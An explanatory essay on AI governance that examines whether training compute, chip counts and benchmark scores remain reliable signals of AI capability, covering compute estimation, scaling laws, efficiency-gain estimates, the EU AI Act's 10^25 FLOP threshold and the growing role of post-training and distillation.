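# Will the Signals Used to Monitor AI Progress Stay Reliable as Training Methods Change?

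## What monitors watch and what makes a signal useful

AI progress monitoring means estimating how capable AI systems are, or soon will be, from things an observer can measure. The observers include regulators, intelligence services, research institutes and, if states ever agree to limit AI, the inspectors of that agreement. Few of them can examine a model while its developer is building it, so they rely on indicators, or signals, such as the number of specialised chips a company holds, the electricity its data centres draw, the computation it uses for training and the scores its models reach on published tests. A signal is useful only while a given reading keeps roughly the same meaning. A change in that meaning over time is called drift.

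Monitors chose most of today's signals when a model's capability came mainly from one very large training run, but developers have since changed how they build models.

### Three uses of monitoring

Legislators use signals to decide who bears a legal duty. They may want to require safety testing and incident reporting only from developers of the most capable models, so they need a way to identify those models before anyone has tested them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of training computation, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Regulators applying such thresholds deal with known companies and rely mostly on what those companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all depend on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

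Governments also want warning of progress by rivals, which are unlikely to report it to them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how an analyst can combine company announcements, press reports and satellite imagery to work out which companies and states have enough computing hardware to build leading models. The resulting estimates are coarse, but they may be good enough for early warning, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still identify the right companies and states.

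Verifying an agreement is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They assume that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced state. Inspectors might have access that an intelligence service lacks, but the party they inspect has a strong motive to falsify the quantity they came to measure. A developer's declared computation figure can therefore be adequate for a domestic law but nearly worthless, on its own, between two states that distrust each other.

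### Inputs, activities and outputs

The signals fall into three groups. Inputs are the resources that go into a model: chips, electrical power and training compute, which is the total number of operations a developer uses to train it. Activities are the training runs, whether the developer declares them or an outsider detects them. Outputs are the results, mainly test scores and product releases.

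Inputs are available early but are only indirect evidence of capability. A warehouse of chips shows that its owner could train a large model, but not whether the owner did so or did it well. Test scores measure capability much more directly, but they arrive late, and outsiders usually see only the models that a developer chooses to show.

### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Before training, the parameters are close to random. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model text cut into fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

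*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) documents this process in unusual detail. Meta pre-trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips at once. It then continued pre-training to increase the length of text the model can take in from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the parameters after pre-training. For Llama, it meant several rounds of training on example instructions and answers, combined with a method that pushes the model towards answers people prefer. The Llama team avoided more complex reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training favours those that score well, because it found this less stable and harder to scale. Post-training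 used relatively little compute at the time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to produce output. A single request needs far less computation than training. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, the total computation used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

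### Two ways to estimate training compute

Monitors measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out two routes to the total, one from the model's design and data and the other from the hardware and the training time. The design route starts from what happens to a single token. To make one prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

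training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches the figure that the Llama Team reported. The formula leaves out the operations by which the model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give an expression for that missing term, and with Llama's published dimensions and its 8,000-token passages it comes to about 2% of the total. The term grows with passage length, so the shortcut is safest when most training uses short passages. Another adjustment matters more. Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, and there the formula takes only those active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its estimates.

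The hardware route needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Llama again allows a check. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* listing, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta reported utilisation of about 41% on its full set of chips. Multiplying these gives about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth above the design-based figure. Hours lost to faults, or spent on stages other than the main run, could explain the gap. An outsider who did not know the utilisation might use the 30% that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues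 recommend for large language models and get 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

An error of that size is tolerable for most purposes, though it would matter for a model just above or below a legal limit. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method is not critical while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Larger errors are also possible. The same chip has twice the peak speed in an 8-bit format, so an observer who guesses the format wrongly and assumes the same utilisation will get an estimate that is off by a factor of two.

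The two methods suit different observers. Counting operations requires the number of parameters and tokens, which in practice the developer has to disclose, and Sastry and colleagues note that companies often do not publish compute figures. The hardware estimate can start from a count of chips and a guess at how long they ran. At Meta's reported speed, 16,384 chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama is a convenient example because Meta published enough for both calculations, but it is old. It ranked third of 67 models when it came out in July 2024, and by mid-2026 Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page placed it 162nd of 240.

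### What a scaling law is

Compute would be of little interest to a monitor if spending more of it did not reliably produce better models. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs. A widely used form, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to data. Raising N or D shrinks the corresponding term, but each equal increase shrinks it by less. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can calculate which combination of N and D gives the lowest loss.

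The Llama Team did this kind of calculation. It trained small models on compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very near what Meta then built. The team also forecast the big model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

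Meta predicted a test result from a compute budget before it had trained the model, which is about as strong as the case for compute gets. But the conditions were narrow. A scaling law holds for a given architecture and training method, and Meta kept both nearly constant between the small runs and the large one.

Loss also predicts useful capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, monitors often care about whether a model gets the answer completely right. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite other cases where task performance levelled off while loss kept falling, and a few benchmarks on which larger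 models did worse than smaller ones.

### Why governments chose compute

Compute appealed to monitors for reasons beyond its correlation with capability. Sastry and colleagues compared it with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and rated it high on four properties. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw tens of megawatts. Chips are excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, unlike talent, and very few firms supply it. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of data-centre AI chip design above 90%. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

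Heim and Koessler gave further reasons for regulators to use training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, so duties can apply during training. Compute also tracks spending. They estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a compute threshold can exclude small firms and universities. They also argued that compute is harder to manipulate than test results. A company that wants to look harmless can deliberately do badly on a test without weakening its model, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model.

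That argument depends on the words "the same methods". Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler conceded a good deal of this. They wrote that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because every link is imperfect, they called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They concluded that it should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. They also foresaw that pre-training might become less important to a model's final capabilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual. Much of the present disagreement about monitoring is over whether the change was in fact gradual.

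### Four tests for a signal

The reasons that these authors give for compute can be generalised into four questions to put to any signal.

- Does it track capability? A higher reading should go with a more capable system, across developers and not only within one company's series of models.
- Can an observer read it early? A signal available before or during training leaves time to act. One that appears at release does not, and some models do their most important work inside the company before any release.
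- Can an outsider check it? The observer needs some route to the number that does not pass through the party under observation.
- Is it costly to fake? Evasion should require giving up capability, or spending a great deal of money and effort on concealment.

In 2024, training compute did fairly well on all four questions and best on how early it was available. A published test score tracked capability more closely, but it wasn't available early and was easy to lower deliberately. Chip counts were easier for an outsider to check than training compute but gave less information about any particular model. How much each question matters also depends on which of the three uses the signal serves. A domestic regulator with legal powers can accept a figure that is hard to check from outside, while a treaty inspector may care most about how hard it is to fake.

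### Three ways a signal can fail

Suppose that an analyst plots every model released in one year, with the logarithm of training compute along the bottom and a capability score up the side. The points scatter around a rising line:

capability score ≈ a + b × log(training compute) + scatter

A year later the analyst plots the new models. If they scatter just as tightly around a parallel but higher line, a has risen and the scale has shifted, so the same compute now yields more capability. Steady improvement in training methods would produce this shift. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes an estimate that better algorithms for language models contribute the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held everywhere, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP would match one trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP eighteen months earlier. The signal still works if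 someone recalibrates it, which requires an independent measure of capability and, for a number written into law, the authority to change that number.

When the link between compute and capability loosens, two models with the same compute may differ widely in what they can do, and no correction factor can fix that. In a mild example, Meta used its 405B Llama model to improve its smaller models during post-training. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train, one fiftieth of the 405B model's total. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. In such cases, an analyst needs a second signal to account for what compute doesn't capture.

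Finally, a signal can become unavailable. Compute may still predict capability as well as ever, but analysts no longer know how much compute a model used, because its developer has stopped publishing the figure or has split training among sites that nobody monitors. Political decisions can also remove a signal. For example, the revocation of the US executive order ended its requirement to report large training runs. Better statistics cannot recover the missing data, so analysts need access to it through reporting requirements, inspections or cooperative chip suppliers.

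## Efficiency gains and fixed compute thresholds

A compute threshold in law is a fixed number of operations, but developers can get more capability from that number as training methods improve. Some improvements change the model's design. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, learns more from each operation than the older LSTM networks it replaced. Other improvements change the training procedure, such as the rule for adjusting parameters or the balance between model size and quantity of text. Better data also helps, because a developer who filters out junk pages uses fewer operations on text from which the model learns little.

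Researchers usually compress all of this into one figure, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. If that factor is g, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

and the time until a capability slips under a threshold is

t = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(g)

Suppose that a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a regulator looks only at training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer can reach that capability unobserved once the requirement falls a hundredfold, which takes about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6, and 1.1 years at g = 60. A legislature could plausibly amend a statute in four years but would struggle to do so in one, so the value of g affects whether the threshold can be updated in time.

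### Estimates of the yearly factor

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on predicting standard bodies of English text. It then added a term for the calendar year to the scaling law that relates loss to parameters and training tokens. With this term, a 2020 model behaves as though it had more parameters and more data than an equally large model from 2015. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months). That is a g of about 2.8, which people usually round to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3.

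The figure is out of date, since the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. It also has a statistical weakness, which its lead author, Anson Ho, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year had equally good software, though some clearly had better methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also reports that a calculation on updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

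Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability scale, then related a model's position on it to its training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with the same training recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Estimates of k come from model families, each trained by a single developer at several sizes with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

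Nearly all the uncertainty in that answer comes from k. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain the difference. Including the statistical error within each family, the range is 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, the capability in the example never falls below the threshold. When the team tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

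The highest well-known figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on how governments could restrain AI development. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses very simple statistics. Scher took a score on a widely used index of ten benchmarks and found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He fitted a line through these models, and its slope gives the yearly saving in training compute at that score. He repeated this at five-point intervals. The median slope gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability gives about 60.

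| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Years for 10^26 to fall to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.8 to 5.3) | 4.2 (2.8 to 7.8) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Scher, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI review, author's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |

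The last row is Ho's own judgement after reviewing the literature, with an 80% interval. Scher's overall view, as distinct from his method's output, is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both therefore think 3 is too low for recent years, though neither would be very surprised by 2.

Some estimates are closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures with halving times between 6 and 8 months: the 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the falling price of AI services. But the last is weak support for a figure about training, because it concerns the cost of running models, which can fall without any change in the cost of training them.

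### Catching up is faster than leading

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the 2024 paper left out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. The larger reason is that Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how long it takes, once somebody has reached a capability with a given amount of compute, for anybody to reach it with less. The other quantity of interest is how far improvements in methods raise the capability of the best models, the frontier, for a given amount of compute. That is harder to measure because it depends on what an older method would have achieved at a scale where nobody tried it.

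Developers catching up to a leader have several advantages. They know that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 calculation because they wanted to measure how a model's capability relates to its own training run. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

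Scher's choice seems right for a fixed threshold. The regulator in the example needs to know when some developer will be able to reach a known capability with less than 10^24 FLOP by any means, including distillation. Catch-up is therefore the relevant rate, and the familiar factor of 3 is a poor basis for deciding how long a threshold will last.

The figure of 60 is still unreliable, because Scher's slopes range from 2 a year at one score to about 30,000 at another. The slope of 30,000 comes from a line that begins with xAI's Grok 3, a very expensive model that reached the score in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the data lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median deserves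 more trust.

Other problems push the estimate upwards at every score. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and the index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training. Reasoning models also do some of their work when a customer uses them, so they appear to need less training compute by comparison. However, the dataset lacks many proprietary models because their compute figures are unavailable, and a critic who raised several of these objections in a comment on the post thought this omission biased the result downwards.

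Comparing two Alibaba models avoids the line-fitting. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and performed better. Those two models alone imply a catch-up rate of about 40 a year. The pair is only an illustration, because Scher chose them partly for their unusual efficiency and the newer one generates far more text per answer. Still, the result would be hard to reconcile with a rate of 3.

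### Gains that depend on scale

The threshold formula divides by the same g for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found reason to doubt it. They first trained small Transformers, changing one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Improvements appear to overlap, so estimates that combine individual gains will overstate the total.

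A factor of 7.9 is far below the 22,000 that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a more demanding one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023, around 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The Transformer and a correction to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both matter more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20, or a factor of 1.3 a year.

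If efficiency gains generally behave like this, capabilities will become achievable with small training budgets more slowly than the formula predicts, because a developer confined to small runs gets less out of each new method. A fixed threshold would then last longer than the headline rates suggest. The same finding means that a rate of progress is hard to interpret without a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one sequence of modern models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

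However, the experiments behind this argument used tiny models, the largest with about 29 million parameters. The conclusions about 2023 rest on extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho calls heroic. He also points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependent gains can't easily do so.

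Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho finds this at least partly convincing. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look different enough in design to account for the millionfold efficiency gain that a factor of 10 a year would imply. Over that period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they wanted their models to have.

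Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, so the data and recipe gains seem to overlap, much as Gundlach's components did.

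The yearly figure is lower than any central estimate in the table because the experiment excluded post-training, machine-written data and distillation, and because 10^19 FLOP is too little compute for many design improvements to help. For thresholds, it matters more which model sizes gain most from better data. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste, while a very large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Design improvements would then favour developers with the most compute, while data improvements would favour those with less. Nobody has run the experiment at a large enough scale to show which effect is stronger. The fast catch-up rates come from years when developers invested heavily in data and distillation, so it would be unwise to rely on scale dependence to keep a threshold effective.

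### Who gets the benefit

Leading developers use better methods too. A company that can match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute usually uses as much compute as before, or more, to train a better one. On this view, the largest training runs continue to produce the most capable models, so a regulator who watches large runs will still see new dangers first.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes these as two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability for everyone, including the leader. In the paper's illustration, a large company is the first to reach "Capability X". A medium-sized firm reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the large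 company has moved well beyond it.

Cheaper hardware speeds up the access effect. In the data Pilz and colleagues cite, the price of AI computation halved about every two years. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year and prices follow that trend, a 10^26 FLOP model that cost $70 million to train could be matched three years later for around $900,000. A threshold counted in FLOP reflects the drop in the number of operations but not the drop in their price.

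Leading developers stay ahead partly because they have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers also keep their best methods secret. Their lead can shrink, though, where extra capability stops being useful, and they can lose it by publishing a model's parameters. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time.

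Whether that is enough depends on what makes a capability dangerous. Sometimes the danger depends on who has the better model. A company trying to find software flaws before attackers do mainly needs a better model than the attackers have, so the performance effect is reassuring. The access effect matters for capabilities that are dangerous even when others have better models. The hundredth copy of a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be as dangerous as the first, and a better model elsewhere might not help much with defence.

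Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as efficiency improves, governments that wanted to prevent the training of a dangerous model would have to keep lowering their compute threshold and watch ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model, he argues, regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible.

These two views of danger call for thresholds that move in opposite directions. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of operations. A relative threshold is tied to the largest run to date, for example at a tenth of its compute, so it rises as developers spend more. Suppose a regulator starts at 10^25 FLOP and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler assumed. After two years the relative threshold has risen to 1.6 × 10^26. A threshold meant to keep catching the same capability has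 to fall, to about 1.1 × 10^24 at g = 3 or 2.8 × 10^23 at g = 6. The two are then more than a hundredfold apart, and an absolute threshold left at 10^25 lies between them and serves neither purpose especially well.

A relative threshold keeps the number of regulated developers manageable, and it suits a regulator looking for capabilities no one has seen before. But it releases models from scrutiny only because someone else has trained a bigger one. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

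### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Two releases in 2025 cast some doubt on the idea that the largest training runs mark the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February after a very large pre-training run, and, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI judged that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model.

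GPT-5 was still much more capable. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its high-effort setting. The gap of 0.56 is about as large as the frontier's average yearly improvement. By the paper's conversion, a developer who kept GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed around 28 times more compute to close the gap. That estimate ranges from about 16 to 106 times more, depending on which Llama family is used for the value of k.

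OpenAI can't have made its pre-training 28 times more efficient in six months. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, though each answer takes more computation. So a good part of the gap reflects a change in where developers use compute, and an observer who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

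GPT-5 also did about as well as Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier and which Epoch AI estimates used roughly five times as much training compute. Extrapolated naively, a fivefold saving in one month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. Ho doubts that this saving reflects any real software progress. More likely, frontier developers differ a lot in how well they use compute.

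These cases are stronger evidence against using compute to rank leading models than against using it to set a threshold. If Grok 4 was the largest run of its time, a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would still have included GPT-5, which used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. A threshold set at a third would have missed one of the best models in the world. A relative threshold should therefore leave a margin wider than the spread in efficiency among the leading companies. GPT-5 may also be an exception. Transformer argued that the race to scale up pre-training was not over, and if developers return to larger runs with the improved methods, the best models will probably again be the ones trained with the most compute.

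### The EU's threshold of 10^25

The EU's AI Act is the main case in which a fixed compute threshold has legal force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model known to have crossed that threshold. The threshold was therefore at the frontier of training compute when legislators were negotiating the law.

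The threshold no longer picks out a single model. Published counts of the models above 10^25 FLOP range from 12 to more than 30. They differ because many developers disclose nothing, so a count depends on outside estimates and on how much uncertainty the person counting will accept. These estimates can be far off. Scher found mistaken figures for a couple of models in Epoch AI's database, which had raised his estimate of progress to 200 a year before he corrected them. Whether a model exceeds the threshold can also depend on which stages of training the rules include, the subject of the next section.

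Reaching GPT-4's level of capability now takes much less training compute. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index that Scher used and was the first model in his data to pass 20. From then until July 2025, the training compute needed for a score of 20 fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year, or roughly 150 over the 28 months. The index probably overstates newer models' capabilities, but even a tenth of that reduction would put the compute needed for GPT-4's level well below the EU's threshold. The law therefore covers models like GPT-4, which set the line in 2023, only if their developers train them inefficiently.

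This leads to opposite complaints, that the threshold is too low and that it is too high. Ansari observes that it has stayed the same while the compute used for leading models doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. That would focus the law on the few largest developers again. Barnett's argument, however, implies that the threshold is already too high, or soon will be, for anyone worried about absolute dangers. Raising it tenfold would exempt models considerably more capable than the first one to cross it. Supporters of the change would have to argue that GPT-4's level turned out to be less dangerous than legislators feared, which is reasonable but can't be established from compute figures.

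The efficiency estimates support Hooker's objection that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a threshold is out of date by about a factor of ten after two years. The estimates are less of a problem for Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, because a filter can tolerate some harmless models above the threshold. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, and it becomes possible sooner if models trained with less compute catch up faster.

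Article 51(3) of the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than amending the Act. But as Ansari points out, the article contains no formula for adjustment, so the Commission has to decide each time whether to raise the threshold to keep up with the largest training runs or lower it to keep covering a fixed level of capability. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in April 2026, when Ansari surveyed the law.

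## What a count of training compute leaves out

When better methods reduce the compute needed for pre-training, legislators can keep a compute threshold current by revising it every year or two, but only while developers divide their compute among the stages of training in roughly the same way. Pre-training took 90 to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and authors from Google DeepMind. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, machine-written training data and help from bigger "teacher" models. An operation at one stage can add far more capability than an operation at another, and the law counts only some of these stages.

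### Where the computation goes

Pre-training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and provides plenty of feedback, because every token gives the model a right answer to learn from. But a large model has little left to learn from much ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a problem instead of a text. The model writes several attempts at a solution, often thousands of tokens long. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Something then has to score each attempt. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the results at almost no cost. Finally, the developer trains the model on the attempts, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so that it becomes more likely to do what the high-scoring attempts did. Altogether:

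RL compute ≈ parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens trained on) + scoring

A developer that trains on every attempt uses 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. One that keeps only a quarter of the attempts uses 14 for each token it keeps, because it also had to generate the attempts it discarded.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model gets one score for a whole attempt, which is far less information per operation than pre-training supplies. RL can still improve performance a lot because the model already has extensive knowledge of mathematics and programming from pre-training. RL trains it to use that knowledge, for example by checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

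Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers use a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good an attempt is. Training the reward model takes compute, and so does running it on every attempt. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to reward models and a "universal verifier". None of the compute used to build a reward model directly updates the final model's parameters, yet inaccurate scores would limit what the final model could learn through RL.

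Synthetic data is training material that another model writes. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this material with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is harder to account for because its developers used models to generate entire practice environments for post-training, including the tasks, the descriptions of available tools and the marking criteria. Developers also use models to judge, filter and expand existing data, for example by adding worked steps to a maths problem.

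In distillation, the developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The closest form of imitation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which show how plausible the alternatives were. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one, Behemoth. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it on the student's training text, and train the student. For each token, running the teacher takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter and training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter, so running a teacher ten times the student's size takes more than three times as much compute as training the student.

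Training the teacher model usually takes even more compute, but one teacher can serve many students and also earn money as a product, so there is no obvious share of its training compute to assign to any one student. Counting all of it for each student would make a modest model look like a frontier model, while counting none of it leaves out the main reason the student is good.

### What reasoning training bought

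The clearest comparison Epoch AI had in 2025 was between two OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1, which first reasons through the problem. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, o1 scored 95%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

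The same compute would have added very little capability if used for more pre-training. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, 10% more compute with an unchanged training recipe adds 0.168 × ln(1.1), or about 0.016. That is roughly ten days of progress at the frontier's average pace.

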